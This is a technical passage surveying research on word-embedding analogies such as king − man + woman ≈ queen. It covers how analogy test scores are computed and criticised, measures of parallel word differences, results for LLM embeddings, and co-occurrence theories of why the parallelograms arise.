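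Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) use this Bayesian picture in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* to analyse how language models learn from examples in a prompt. They assume that any two tasks produce examples with different probabilities. Under this assumption, the error shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, at a rate that depends on the competing task hardest to distinguish from the right one. It stops shrinking when it reaches the error caused by the model's departure from ideal Bayesian reasoning.

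That departure can be large. Si and colleagues replaced half of their 16 examples with ones that fitted only the rule they wanted the model to follow. Eight such examples should be enough for an ideal reader to identify the rule. Yet the instruction-trained model followed it only 66% of the time when the rule was the type of text, and 52% when the rule was whether the two sentences shared words. The model followed the text-type rule far more often, 95.5% of the time, when they kept the ambiguous examples but replaced the labels 0 and 1 with words that named the type of text. The instruction-trained model dates from 2022, so these percentages are weak evidence about current models.

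Later work still finds differences between people and models. In the number game, players see one or more numbers that belong to an unknown concept and judge which others belong. The number 16 might suggest powers of two or numbers near 16. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, found that people switched flexibly between mathematical rules and numerical closeness, while language models relied more on the rules. People could also generalise from a single number, whereas the models needed more examples.

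### From answers to internal vectors

The answer "subject" reflects a particular reading of "diary" and "person", but a model could produce it through many different internal computations, not only by subtracting one word vector from another.

Liu and colleagues looked for parallelograms inside the four models whose internals they could inspect. At every fourth layer, they measured how nearly parallel the differences between word vectors were, then checked whether this predicted human ratings. The standardised effect was 0.193 for GloVe, 0.094 for Gemma and between 0.033 and 0.041 for the other three models. Vectors taken from the words in the context of the full analogy predicted the ratings even less well. The researchers found little evidence that the models solve analogies by forming parallelograms internally. However, their test measured how well the geometry predicts people's judgements,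 and it used whole vectors, so a model that holds a relation in a small part of each vector could show only a weak effect.

Interfering with a model while it works provides more direct evidence. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) used problems such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to what?" The researchers blocked the flow of information from individual words to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Blocking "Jane Austen" or "*1984*" in the middle to upper layers harmed the model's answers most. The researchers could also recover the relation "author of" from the vectors at those words more often when the model answered correctly. But they had excluded relations that allow several answers, so their results concern cases where the relation was already clear.

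In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied ambiguous examples, mainly in a small model, Gemma 2 2B. When a prompt contains examples of a task, certain model components called attention heads combine information from them into a vector that represents the task. Adding that vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples can make it perform the task. The researchers used two ambiguous examples for every unambiguous one. An ambiguous example might fit both a rule that changes certain letters and a rule that copies the word unchanged. The heads drew more heavily on the unambiguous examples, and did so even more when the model could compare the examples.

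The model therefore partly determines which reading applies while it processes the prompt. The resulting vector depends on all the examples together, so the same pair can give a different vector when it appears in a different set of examples. By contrast, the difference between the output vectors for "king" and "queen" is fixed before the model processes any prompt.

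## What analogy test scores measure

The usual evidence that queen − king matches woman − man is a score on an analogy test. Each question has the form "a is to b as c is to what?", and the score is the share of questions for which the word nearest to c + b − a is the expected answer. Papers published between 2016 and 2020 showed that the score depends on several things besides whether the differences between paired words are parallel, and that on some word lists parallel differences contribute little to it.

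### The scoring rule and the two main test sets

For a question with the words a, b and c, the program's answer is

x* = argmax cos(x, c + b − a), with x ∉ {a, b, c}

Argmax means the word x in the vocabulary that gives the largest cosine. The condition on the right excludes the three words in the question from the search.

If all word vectors have length 1, the same rule can be written without any differences between words. The answer is then the word x that maximises

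cos(x, c) + cos(x, b) − cos(x, a)

So "queen" scores highest if it is close to "king" and "woman" and far from "man". Swapping "king" and "woman" in the question doesn't change the score, so a correct answer isn't evidence for the gender reading of the question over the royalty reading. Rogers and colleagues consider this interchangeability a reason not to treat the arithmetic as a model of meaning. They point out that adding "remarry" minus "marry" to "write" makes some sense, but adding "write" minus "marry" to "remarry" does not.

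Most published scores come from two sets of questions. The older is the 2013 word2vec test set, usually called the Google test set. Two of its 14 lists cover capital cities and supply 57% of the questions about meaning, while the gender list supplies 506 questions, under 3% of the whole set.

Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, introduced a more balanced set, the Bigger Analogy Test Set or BATS. It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, in four groups of ten:

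- inflection, such as "student" and "students"
- word formation, such as "home" and "homeless"
- lexicographic relations, such as the synonyms "sofa" and "couch" or the opposites "up" and "down"
- encyclopedic relations, such as "Athens" and "Greece" or "dog" and "bark"

In the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), the male–female list, with pairs like "actor" and "actress", is in the encyclopedic group. GloVe vectors that scored 80.4% on the Google questions scored only 28.5% on BATS.

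### Letting the program answer with a question word

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, ran the Google questions on word2vec vectors without excluding the three words in each question from the possible answers. For questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?", the nearest word to c + b − a was c in 93% of cases and b in another 5%. The nearest word to a sum like king − man + woman is therefore usually the starting word, "king".

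Others found the same with different vectors. Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, reported that accuracy on the Google set fell from 71.85% to 19.42% for the standard 300-dimensional GloVe vectors when question words were allowed as answers. When the program wrongly answered with a question word, 99% of the time it was the word paired with the expected answer, such as "king" for "queen". Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, measured a drop from 0.74 to 0.21 with the word2vec vectors that Google had trained on news. They pair "man" with "king" in the question, so their example of a typical answer is "man is to king as woman is to king".

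Excluding the three question words from the possible answers is defensible, since Linzen notes that anyone who understands the task would also rule them out. But success then depends partly on a person's understanding of the task, so it no longer shows how the vectors are arranged.

Excluding the question words from the possible answers can also remove the right answer. Rogers and colleagues give the example "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", whose answer is also "white". Several lists in BATS have this problem, including countries and their languages. Excluding only the question words can still leave in wrong answers that are variants of them. Given "cherry is to red as potato is to what?", the vectors that Gladkova and colleagues tested produced "potatoes".

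### Rules that ignore the first pair

If c + b − a usually lands nearest to c, the program's answer will often be whichever other word is closest to c. Linzen tested a rule that ignores a and b and returns the nearest neighbour of c, and it got 70% of the plural questions right. Rogers and colleagues found that using the full arithmetic on that list added only about ten percentage points. Even subtracting the difference vector instead of adding it gave the right plural 45% of the time. Because "bananas" is close to "banana", a program can find it without using a direction for plurals.

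Plurals were the extreme case. Averaged over all 14 lists, the full rule scored 0.60 and the nearest-neighbour rule 0.24, so the first pair usually helped a good deal. How much it helped varied across the three sets of vectors Linzen compared, which differed in how many neighbouring words the training program used. The set with the lowest overall score (0.53), and so the worst by the usual standard, had the largest advantage over the nearest-neighbour rule (0.42). It therefore gave the best evidence of consistent differences.

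Reversing the questions gives another check. If the arrows from "Athens" to "Greece" and from "Paris" to "France" are parallel, so are the arrows back, and a test of parallel arrows should give the same score in both directions. Linzen found that reversing the questions lowered accuracy by 0.11 on average. For American cities and their states, it fell from 0.69 to 0.17, which is understandable because a state has many cities and the reversed question has no single answer. But it also fell from 0.90 to 0.53 for well-known capitals, where each country has one. The full rule tended to lose the most accuracy on the same lists as the nearest-neighbour rule, with a correlation of 0.72 between their losses.

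Rogers and colleagues found that accuracy on BATS fell steadily as the answer got farther from c. They also asked for the word that relates to "marry" as "reacquire" relates to "acquire", and repeated the question with nine other verbs that take "re-". Only "apply" and "reapply" led to "remarry". "Acquire" and "reacquire" led to "fiancée", and "appear" and "reappear" led to "marries". The distance from "marry" to "remarry" is the same in all ten questions, so the differing answers must come from differences between the arrows that connect each verb to its "re-" form, even though adding "re-" is among the most regular patterns in English.

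*On the Information Content of Predictions in Word Analogy Tests* (Montalvão, 2022) measures in bits how much each part of an analogy question narrows the search for the answer. Each bit halves the number of remaining candidates, so picking one word from a vocabulary of 400,000 takes 18.6 bits. For the Google questions, knowing that the answer is close to the third word, c, supplied 15.3 bits on average, and the first pair added only 1.8. For the lexicographic relations in BATS, using the first pair lost about one bit, which doubled the number of words to search.

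This comparison understates the first pair's contribution, because most of the 15 bits go to ruling out hundreds of thousands of words that nobody would consider. On the Google family list, which contains the gender pairs, closeness to c left only about 1.7 bits to find. The first pair supplied 1.2 of them, raising Montalvão's smoothed measure of accuracy from 30.1% to 68.5%.

### Questions without a correct answer

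An accuracy score needs an answer key, which is easy to write for "he is to actor as she is to what?", but Nissim and colleagues argue that many popular questions have no single correct answer. In "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?", the obvious unprejudiced reply is "computer programmer", but the usual rule excludes any word that appears in the question. The news vectors gave "computer programmer" when this rule was removed, and "homemaker", the answer made famous by the 2016 paper on sexist associations, when it was applied.

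Other methods do find bias in word vectors, and Nissim and colleagues don't conclude that the vectors are free of it. The second answer, "computer programmer", isn't good evidence that they are unbiased either. The rule returns one of the words in the question most of the time, so it would probably give that answer whatever the vectors encoded about women and work.

Their question "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" is closer to the problem with king and queen. The top answer was "gynaecologist", with "obstetrician" and "midwife" also in the first ten. The training text may associate these jobs with women, but the patients in these jobs are women too. The question doesn't specify whether "man" and "woman" refer to the doctor or to the patient. When the researchers asked "man is to doctor as dog is to what?", they got "veterinarian", and replacing "man" with "woman" gave the same answer.

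Loose questions also make it easier for researchers to find the answers they expect. Nissim and colleagues describe a 2019 paper on racial bias in which Thomas Manzini and others accidentally entered their questions the wrong way round. They still found answers that fitted the stereotypes they were looking for, by choosing from further down the list of nearest words.

### Splitting the score into parts

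Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, worked out why the score behaves like this. Write d for the expected answer, and give the two difference vectors names:

o = b − a and p = d − c

For man, woman, king and queen, o is woman − man and p is queen − king. The score of the expected answer is the cosine between c + o and d. Leaving aside the division by the lengths, that is the dot product

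(c + o) · d = c · d + o · d

Since d = c + p, the last term splits again:

(c + o) · d = c · d + o · p + o · c

The first term, c · d, is the within-pair similarity, or how close "king" and "queen" are to each other. The second, o · p, is how well the two difference vectors agree, which is what the test is supposed to measure. The last term, o · c, doesn't involve d, so it is the same for every candidate answer and can't affect which one is chosen.

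Fournier and colleagues computed the three terms for all 40 BATS relations with the word2vec news vectors. Within-pair similarity was the largest term. The agreement term was positive for every relation but almost always smaller than within-pair similarity.

The same algebra explains why c wins when the search includes it. Suppose all word vectors have length 1. The candidate c then scores c · c + o · c, which is 1 + o · c, so d beats c only if

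o · p > 1 − c · d

The squared length of p is 2 − 2(c · d), which is twice the right-hand side. If o and p are equally long, o · p is that squared length times the cosine of the angle between them. The condition is then that the cosine is greater than 0.5, which means the angle is less than 60 degrees.

Suppose "king" and "queen" have a cosine of 0.6, and queen − king and woman − man are equally long with a cosine of 0.3. The agreement term is then 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. "Queen" scores 0.6 + 0.24 = 0.84 plus the remainder, and "king" scores 1 plus the same remainder, so "king" ranks higher. If "king" is excluded, "queen" will probably rank first, mostly because of its 0.6 cosine with "king".

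Rogers and colleagues, like Schluter, had offered a different explanation, that b − a is too short to move c far. Fournier and colleagues reject this because the difference vectors in their data were about as long as the word vectors. Adding one moves the point a long way, but to a place where there are no words, so c is still the nearest word. The arithmetic fails mainly because the difference vectors point in different directions.

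Similarity within a pair is relevant, because if "king" and "queen" differed only in gender, their vectors should be close together. But two words can be close for many reasons, so closeness doesn't show that they differ in the same way as "man" and "woman".

### Offset concentration

An obvious remedy is to drop the analogy questions and measure the angles between the difference vectors directly. For a list of N pairs, scale each difference vector to length 1 and call the results o₁ to o_N. Fournier and colleagues define the offset concentration as the average cosine over all pairs of arrows:

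OCS = (1 / N(N − 1)) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ oᵢ · oⱼ

It is 1 if all the arrows are parallel and about 0 if they point in random directions. (Comparing each arrow with the average arrow gives higher numbers, because the average contains every arrow it is compared with.)

For the word2vec vectors, inflections had an offset concentration of 0.295, well below the 0.5 that the arithmetic needs when c is allowed as an answer. Accordingly, accuracy on the inflection questions was 68.6% with the exclusion and 9.9% without it. Still, 0.295 is well above what unrelated arrows would give in 300 dimensions, where they are nearly at right angles.

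Arrows can be roughly parallel even when the words they join are unrelated. Programs such as word2vec put country names in one region of the space and city names in another, so all arrows from a country to a city point in broadly the same direction, including the arrow from France to Beijing.

Schluter imagined swapping the vectors of "Dane" and "Frenchman" while leaving "Danish" and "French" where they are. The words for nationalities would still form the same cluster, with the same average similarity, but the pairs would no longer form parallelograms. Since the programs learn only from the contexts in which words occur, Schluter saw no reason why they should produce the correct arrangement rather than the swapped one. Schluter also warned against plots in which lines join countries to their capitals, because if each group of words forms a cluster, flattening the two groups onto a page will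 usually make the lines look parallel.

### Pairing consistency and the shuffling control

To separate the two effects, Fournier and colleagues compared true pairs with shuffled ones. For example, swapping the cities in France–Paris and China–Beijing gives France–Beijing and China–Paris. The shuffled arrows still run from countries to cities, so they should be as parallel as the true arrows if the vectors represent only the difference between the two classes. If moving from a country in a fixed direction leads to its own capital, the true arrows should be more parallel.

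A little algebra shows what the shuffling does. Let u be the step from countries in general to cities in general, and let v be the step from things French to things Chinese. In a perfect parallelogram, both true arrows equal u. The shuffled arrows are u + v, from France to Beijing, and u − v, from China to Paris. Their dot product is

(u + v) · (u − v) = |u|² − |v|²

This is positive whenever the step between the classes is longer than the step between the two countries. So even mismatched pairs have fairly parallel arrows if the classes are far enough apart.

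The pairs with "king" and "queen" can be shuffled in the same way. In the invented space with coordinates for female, royal and card rank, the true arrows had a cosine of 0.98. The shuffled arrows, king to woman (2, −1, −0.6) and man to queen (2, 1, 0.2), have a cosine of 0.55. Someone who measured only the shuffled pairs might still think 0.55 was impressive.

The pairing consistency score turns this comparison into a number. For a list of true pairs, compute the cosine between every two arrows. Shuffle the list, avoiding true pairs, and do the same. Then find the probability that a cosine drawn at random from the true list is larger than one drawn from the shuffled list. Statisticians call this the area under the curve, or AUC. The score is the average over S shuffles, of which the researchers used 50:

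PCS = (1 / S) Σₛ AUC(true cosines, cosines in shuffle s)

A score of 1 means the true arrows are always more parallel than the shuffled ones, and 0.5 means the pairing makes no difference.

As a further control, the researchers built mismatched lists, for instance by joining singular nouns to randomly chosen past-tense verbs. Such lists have no relation to find, and their pairing consistency was 0.50, as it should be. These are the averages for the word2vec vectors, where the range for mismatched lists covers words taken from the same group of relations and from different groups:

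| Relations | Offset concentration, real pairs | Offset concentration, mismatched lists | Pairing consistency, real pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 0.295 | 0.147 to 0.175 | 0.851 |
| Word formation | 0.156 | 0.120 to 0.173 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic | 0.198 | 0.223 to 0.260 | 0.559 |
| Lexicographic | 0.031 | 0.093 to 0.134 | 0.539 |

For encyclopedic and lexicographic relations, the arrows were closer to parallel in the mismatched lists than in the real lists. Pairing random words with the second words of the encyclopedic pairs also gave a concentration of 0.204, slightly above the real figure. So moderately parallel arrows in such lists are not evidence that the paired words are related.

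The results for inflections are much better. A consistency of 0.851 is hard to explain unless the offset from "student" to "students" is roughly the same as the offset from "cat" to "cats". Fournier and colleagues conclude that the standard test is faulty and researchers should abandon it, but that the regularities it was meant to detect are partly real. That seems right for grammar. The average effect is small for the two groups of relations about meaning, which is unsurprising for some lists. The synonyms "sofa" and "couch", for example, could be listed in either order, so there is no reason to expect a common direction from one synonym to the other.

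Pairing consistency, the better measure, also changes which vectors score best. Fournier and colleagues tested Numberbatch, a set of vectors built partly from a database of general knowledge. On inflections, it got 36.0% of the analogy questions right, compared with 68.6% for word2vec, but its pairing consistency was 0.924, higher than word2vec's 0.851. Numberbatch had the highest consistency of the six sets of vectors in all four groups.

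Pairing consistency can show that the vectors match "queen" with "king" better than with "man", but not whether the arrows from male to female words have gender, frequency or both in common. If the female word is the rarer one in every pair, shuffling the female words doesn't change the average drop in frequency, so the drop makes both the true and the shuffled arrows more parallel.

A low score is also ambiguous, because it can occur even when a gender direction exists. The vectors might separate female words from male ones along a clear direction while the two words of each pair also differ in many other ways, as "king" and "queen" differ in rank and use. The difference between one pair's vectors would then be a poor guide to the right partner for another word.

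### Results for gender words

The male–female pairs in BATS belong to the encyclopedic group, where the average consistency was 0.559. That average covers ten very different lists, including the colours of things and the homes of animals, so it provides little evidence about gender.

Other studies report only accuracy for gender lists, and their figures vary widely. Gladkova and colleagues got 20% to 25% right on the BATS gender list, depending on how many neighbouring words they counted, and 69% to 79% on capitals with the same vectors. Montalvão got 68.5% on the Google gender list with GloVe. The studies used different word lists and different vectors, so it isn't clear which is responsible for the gap. The variation does mean that the neat result for king, queen, man and woman is a poor guide to how gender pairs behave in general.

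Rogers and colleagues tested LRCos, a method that doesn't rely on parallel differences between word pairs. It trains a classifier to recognise the class of the answer, for example by distinguishing "sister", "wife" and "woman" from random words, and then looks for a word that is close to "king" and belongs to that class. Across BATS it was considerably more accurate than the vector arithmetic, and it did just as well when the question words were allowed as answers. The vectors evidently contain information that the arithmetic doesn't retrieve. But LRCos doesn't use the pairing of the words, so its success supports the claim that membership in a class such as "female words" can be measured from the vectors, not the claim that the differences between paired words are parallel.

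### Rotations work almost as well

Even a high score on a fair test would not show what kind of regularity relates the paired words. Adding a fixed vector moves every word by the same amount in the same direction. In *Rotate King to get Queen*, Ethayarajh (2019) asked whether a rotation could relate the pairs instead. A rotation, here including reflections, multiplies each word vector by a matrix R with RᵀR = I, which preserves lengths and angles. It moves different words in different directions, so if the rule were a rotation, the arrows from king to queen and from man to woman would not generally be parallel.

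Ethayarajh first averaged the difference vectors of all the pairs on a list, such as the male–female pairs, to get a vector t. He then took 2,000 random words from the vocabulary, added t to each, and calculated the rotation that came closest to turning the original vectors into the shifted ones. He did the same for linear maps in general, which may also stretch the space. Finally, he applied each operation to the first word of every pair and checked whether the word nearest the result was the second word of the pair.

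| Operation | Average accuracy, 14 Google lists | Family list |
|---|---|---|
| Adding t | 0.782 | 0.913 |
| Rotation | 0.761 | 0.913 |
| Any linear map | 0.798 | 0.913 |

On the family list, addition and an operation that uses no single direction found the right word equally often. Getting from "king" to "queen" by addition therefore does not prove that the vectors represent gender as a single direction.

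The result is weaker than it may look, because Ethayarajh fitted the rotations to imitate the addition of t rather than finding them independently in the data, and t came from the same pairs that he used for testing. He chose this procedure because the lists have too few pairs to fit a 300-by-300 matrix directly. The experiment does show that the accuracy test is too coarse to tell the operations apart. The nearest word to a point stays the same over a fairly large region, and the results of both operations fall inside that region.

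### Measurements since 2020

Most of these criticisms concern vectors from word2vec and GloVe, which are more than ten years old. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) ran BATS on 13 sets of vectors, seven of them from large language models. They kept the exclusion. The table shows some of their results under the standard rule and under a stricter one, which picks the word whose difference from c is most nearly parallel to b − a.

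| Vectors | Standard rule | Parallel differences only |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ada-002 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Google's PaLM 2 Gecko | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| GloVe | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| word2vec | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The two best sets come from models built to produce embeddings, and they improve only modestly on GloVe. Every set does much worse when only parallel differences count, as one would expect from the decomposition by Fournier and colleagues.

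The 2024 version of *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* reports scores by type of relation and compares the standard arithmetic rule with a simpler one that returns the word most similar to one of the question words. With the PaLM vectors, the arithmetic rule scored 0.743 on inflections and the simpler rule scored 0.270. On encyclopedic relations, which include the gender list, they scored 0.118 and 0.030. On lexicographic relations they scored 0.122 and 0.108, so the arithmetic added almost nothing. As with older models, the evidence for regular differences is strong for grammatical relations and much weaker for relations of meaning.

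Analogies between word forms, such as "try" and "trying", may no longer be much of a test. According to the survey by Petersen and colleagues, some recent systems solve them almost perfectly, but these analogies are easy to solve without understanding the words. Anyone shown "try" and "trying" can turn the made-up verb "zoop" into "zooping".

The Llama models may have regular differences despite their low scores. Mahajan and colleagues gave each model a single word and took the vector from its last layer, averaging across tokens if the word had several. In the Llama models, that vector serves mainly to predict what follows the word. The experiment did not test the Llama models' output vectors.

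## Why word differences line up: theory and altered training text

Difference vectors between related words are more parallel than those between shuffled pairs, at least for grammatical forms. Most theories of why this happens start from counts of how often words occur near each other in the training text. The same counts also indicate what a difference vector contains besides the intended concept.

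### Ratios of neighbouring words

Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, compared the words that occur near "ice" with those that occur near "steam" in a corpus of 6 billion tokens. "Solid" was 8.9 times as likely near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" was about 12 times as likely near "steam" as near "ice". The ratios were close to 1 for "water" (1.36), which is related to both words, and for "fashion" (0.96), which is related to neither. The ratios therefore show which words distinguish ice from steam, but the raw probabilities do not. For example, "water" is far more common near "ice" than "solid" is, but it is also common near "steam".

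Pennington and colleagues then looked for vectors whose differences would reproduce these ratios. As in skip-gram, each word k has a second vector for its role as a neighbour, written c(k) here. They wanted the dot product of v(ice) − v(steam) with c(k) to determine the ratio for k. Subtraction on one side has to match division on the other, and the exponential function converts one into the other. For any two words i and j, this gives

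(v(i) − v(j)) · c(k) = log [P(k | i) / P(k | j)]

where P(k | i) is the probability of finding k near i. The finished program adds a constant for each word and fits the logarithms of the counts.

GloVe's inventors chose this formula, so it is no surprise that GloVe vectors roughly obey it. Word2vec arrives at the same formula without anyone having planned it. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg proved in 2014 that skip-gram, if it fits its training data perfectly, satisfies

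v(i) · c(k) = log [p(i, k) / (p(i) p(k))] − log m

Here m is the number of random words the program draws for each real neighbour. The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur together than by chance. Subtracting the equation for j from the equation for i cancels log m and p(k) and leaves the log ratio above.

Real vectors fit the theory only approximately, because a few hundred numbers cannot reproduce hundreds of thousands of ratios. Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, trained word2vec on a small Wikipedia corpus and compared each vector with one calculated linearly from the PMI table. The correlation averaged 0.64 across the 10,000 most common words and was 0.83 for "king".

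### The formula applied to king and queen

For "king" and "queen" the formula becomes

(v(queen) − v(king)) · c(k) = log [P(k | queen) / P(k | king)]

Each context word k therefore adds one requirement, and the difference vector must satisfy all of them as closely as possible. The signs in the table are what one would expect from ordinary English text, not measurements.

| Context word | queen − king | woman − man |
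|---|---|---|
| she, her | positive | positive |
| his, beard | negative | negative |
| throne | near zero | near zero |
| checkmate | negative | near zero |
| hearts | positive, if the text mentions *Alice in Wonderland* often | near zero |
| Freddie | positive, from Freddie Mercury of the band Queen | near zero |
| Luther | negative, from Martin Luther King | near zero |

The pronouns shift both differences in the same direction, which is how subtraction could isolate gender. "Throne" cancels out because it is common near both royal words. The last four rows affect only one of the two differences, so they make them less parallel.

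The unrelated contributions can be large. If "she" were four times as likely near "queen" as near "king", its log ratio would be 1.4, whereas if "Luther" were a hundred times as likely near "king", its log ratio would be −4.6. In GloVe's fit, a word pair's weight also stops rising once its count reaches 100, so a name that occurs near "king" 100 times counts as much as a pronoun that occurs near it 100,000 times.

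However, "she", "her", "wife", "mother", "actress" and many other words distinguish female words from male ones across the whole vocabulary, while "Luther" distinguishes only "king" from nearly all other words. A program with only a few hundred dimensions reduces its total error more by giving a dimension to a pattern that affects thousands of words than to one that affects a single word.

### Conditions for an exact parallelogram

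Pennington and colleagues had offered the ratios as motivation. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, proved that for vectors that fit the word2vec formula perfectly, queen − king equals woman − man if and only if

P(w | king) / P(w | queen) = P(w | man) / P(w | woman)

for every word w in the vocabulary. The proof is short. If the ratios agree for w, then the formula makes the dot product of c(w) with (queen − king) − (woman − man) equal to zero. If that holds for every w, and the neighbour vectors span the whole space, the only vector that fits is zero, so the two differences are equal. The same steps work in reverse.

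The condition is very hard to meet. The word "Luther" is enough to break it in any text that mentions Martin Luther King, so the equation can only be approximate for these four words.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also derived a condition that depends only on the four words in the analogy. It uses a quantity that they call co-occurrence shifted PMI:

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y) = log [p(x, y)² / (p(x) p(y))]

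Under the proof's assumptions, the squared distance between two word vectors falls linearly as the csPMI of the words rises, so pairs with equal csPMI are equally far apart. The vectors for king, queen, man and woman form a parallelogram exactly when they lie in one plane, csPMI(king, queen) equals csPMI(man, woman), and csPMI(king, man) equals csPMI(queen, woman). The proof assumes that the model fits perfectly, that every word's neighbour vector is its main vector multiplied by the same constant, and that every word has the same chance of occurring near another copy of itself.

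The evidence for this theory is moderate. For random word pairs in Wikipedia, squared distance and negative csPMI had a correlation of 0.50. Across the 14 lists of the Google test set, accuracy was lower where csPMI varied more from pair to pair (correlation −0.70). Common capitals had a variance of 0.35 and an accuracy of 95%, while currencies had a variance of 4.0 and an accuracy of 9%. The family list reached 84% despite a variance of 2.9.

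Counts from a web corpus allow a rough check of whether the king-queen and man-woman sides of the parallelogram are equal. *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings* (Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos, 2020) reports 220,958 occurrences of "king", 52,262 of "queen" and 5,498 of the two in the same sentence. For "man", "woman" and the pair, the counts are 751,262, 296,915 and 36,189. Squaring each joint count and dividing by the product of the two single counts gives 0.0026 for king and queen and 0.0059 for man and woman, with natural logarithms of −5.9 and −5.1. By this measure the two sides are not equal, but the gap of 0.8 is smaller than the typical spread among family pairs in Wikipedia, about 1.7.

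This condition uses the csPMI of "king" and "queen", a single number that reflects how often writers mention the two together. The condition does not refer to gender, and a pair of words with a completely different relation could have the same csPMI.

The ratio formula compares probabilities given "king" or given "queen", so it doesn't depend on how common the two words are. But under the assumptions of Ethayarajh and colleagues, the squared length of a vector increases as its word becomes rarer. In the web corpus, "king" is about four times as common as "queen", and "man" is two and a half times as common as "woman". Under these assumptions, the female word in each pair therefore has the longer vector, so word frequency can affect both differences.

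### The paraphrase account and its rebuttal

Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, proposed a different explanation. They say that "king" paraphrases the set {man, royal} if the words around "king" have the same distribution as the words around places where "man" and "royal" both occur. In the case of an analogy, both sides are sets. "Man is to king as woman is to queen" holds if {man, queen} paraphrases {king, woman}, which means that for every context word c

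p(c | man, queen) ≈ p(c | king, woman)

They proved that the vectors then satisfy

v(queen) = v(king) − v(man) + v(woman) + error

The error has two sources. The paraphrase error is the amount by which the two distributions above differ. The dependence error arises when the words within a set occur together more or less often than they would by chance, and part of it cancels if "man" and "queen" depend on each other in much the same way as "king" and "woman" do. In an example computed from Wikipedia text, the total error was smaller for "queen" than for other candidate words.

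This account defines "man is to king" precisely, as a set of words to add and a set to subtract, but it does not identify the concept the words share. Adding "royal" to "man" might work, but so would adding "queen" and subtracting "woman". Allen and Hospedales show that all sets that work for an analogy are equivalent up to the dependence error. They also note that the converse of the theorem does not hold. Vectors can form a parallelogram without any paraphrase, because errors can cancel or disappear when the program compresses the PMI table into fewer dimensions.

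Fournier and Dunbar tested whether the required paraphrases exist. They searched 100 million characters of Wikipedia text for the word sets that the BATS questions require, such as "king" and "woman" within a window of five words. Only 16% of the sets occurred, yet word2vec vectors trained on the same text with the same window reached the usual accuracy.

Fournier and Dunbar measured how close the paraphrases were for the sets that did occur. They took all 100 million pairs of the 10,000 most common words and ranked each pair by how well it paraphrased one side of an analogy. If paraphrase explained the analogies, the other side should have ranked near the top, but on the male–female list its average rank was about 12 million.

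A corpus this small gives noisy estimates for combinations of three words, and a larger one would probably improve the ranks. But the program had only the small corpus to learn from, so it must have found its parallelograms some other way. The ratio condition avoids this problem because it requires only counts of two words at a time.

### Words as bundles of attributes

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* offers a reason why language should come close to meeting the ratio condition, which would make a parallelogram exact. Its model describes each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and female, and each attribute affects the word's neighbours independently of the others. Let M(i, j) be how many times as often words i and j occur together as chance would predict. In the model, M(i, j) is a product with one factor for each attribute.

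The simplest case has two attributes and four words. Write r = 1 for royal words and −1 for the rest, and g = 1 for female words and −1 for male ones. If both values of each attribute are equally common, then

M(i, j) = (1 + s_r r_i r_j)(1 + s_g g_i g_j)

The strengths s_r and s_g lie between 0 and 1. With s_g = 0.4, for example, two words of the same gender occur together 1.4 times as often as they otherwise would, and two words of different gender 0.6 times as often. Multiplying out gives

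M(i, j) = 1 + s_r r_i r_j + s_g g_i g_j + s_r s_g (r_i g_i)(r_j g_j)

Each term corresponds to an eigenvector of M. An eigenvector is a pattern of one number per word that comes out unchanged, except for a scale factor, when M multiplies it. The factor is the eigenvalue, and the best vectors with K dimensions use the K patterns with the largest eigenvalues. Here the patterns are a constant, royalty, gender, and the product of royalty and gender, and their eigenvalues are 4, 4s_r, 4s_g and 4s_r s_g. The constant is the same for every word, so subtraction removes it. The other three give these coordinates:

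| Word | Royalty | Gender | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | √s_r | −√s_g | −√(s_r s_g) |
| queen | √s_r | √s_g | √(s_r s_g) |
| man | −√s_r | −√s_g | √(s_r s_g) |
| woman | −√s_r | √s_g | −√(s_r s_g) |

Subtracting gives

queen − king = (0, 2√s_g, 2√(s_r s_g))

woman − man = (0, 2√s_g, −2√(s_r s_g))

The two differences have the same gender component but opposite product components. The product has the smallest eigenvalue, so a program that keeps only the top three patterns drops it, and the parallelogram is exact. If the program keeps all four, the cosine between the two differences is (1 − s_r) / (1 + s_r), which is 0.67 for s_r = 0.2 and 0.33 for s_r = 0.5. The angle depends on how strongly royalty affects a word's neighbours, but not on the strength of gender.

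Taking logarithms removes the problem, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. Since r_i r_j and g_i g_j can only be 1 or −1,

log M(i, j) = constant + γ_r r_i r_j + γ_g g_i g_j, where γ = ½ log [(1 + s) / (1 − s)]

The product term is now gone, so queen − king and woman − man both equal (0, 2√γ_g), whatever the strengths. Word2vec and GloVe fit logarithms of co-occurrence counts, which would explain why they produce parallelograms. In tests on Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, vectors computed from log M solved more analogies than vectors computed from M.

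Real vocabularies don't have a word for every combination of attributes, but the model still works when many words are missing. In a test with 12 attributes, the researchers deleted 85% of the words at random and added noise to the counts, and vectors with at least 12 dimensions still solved the analogies very well.

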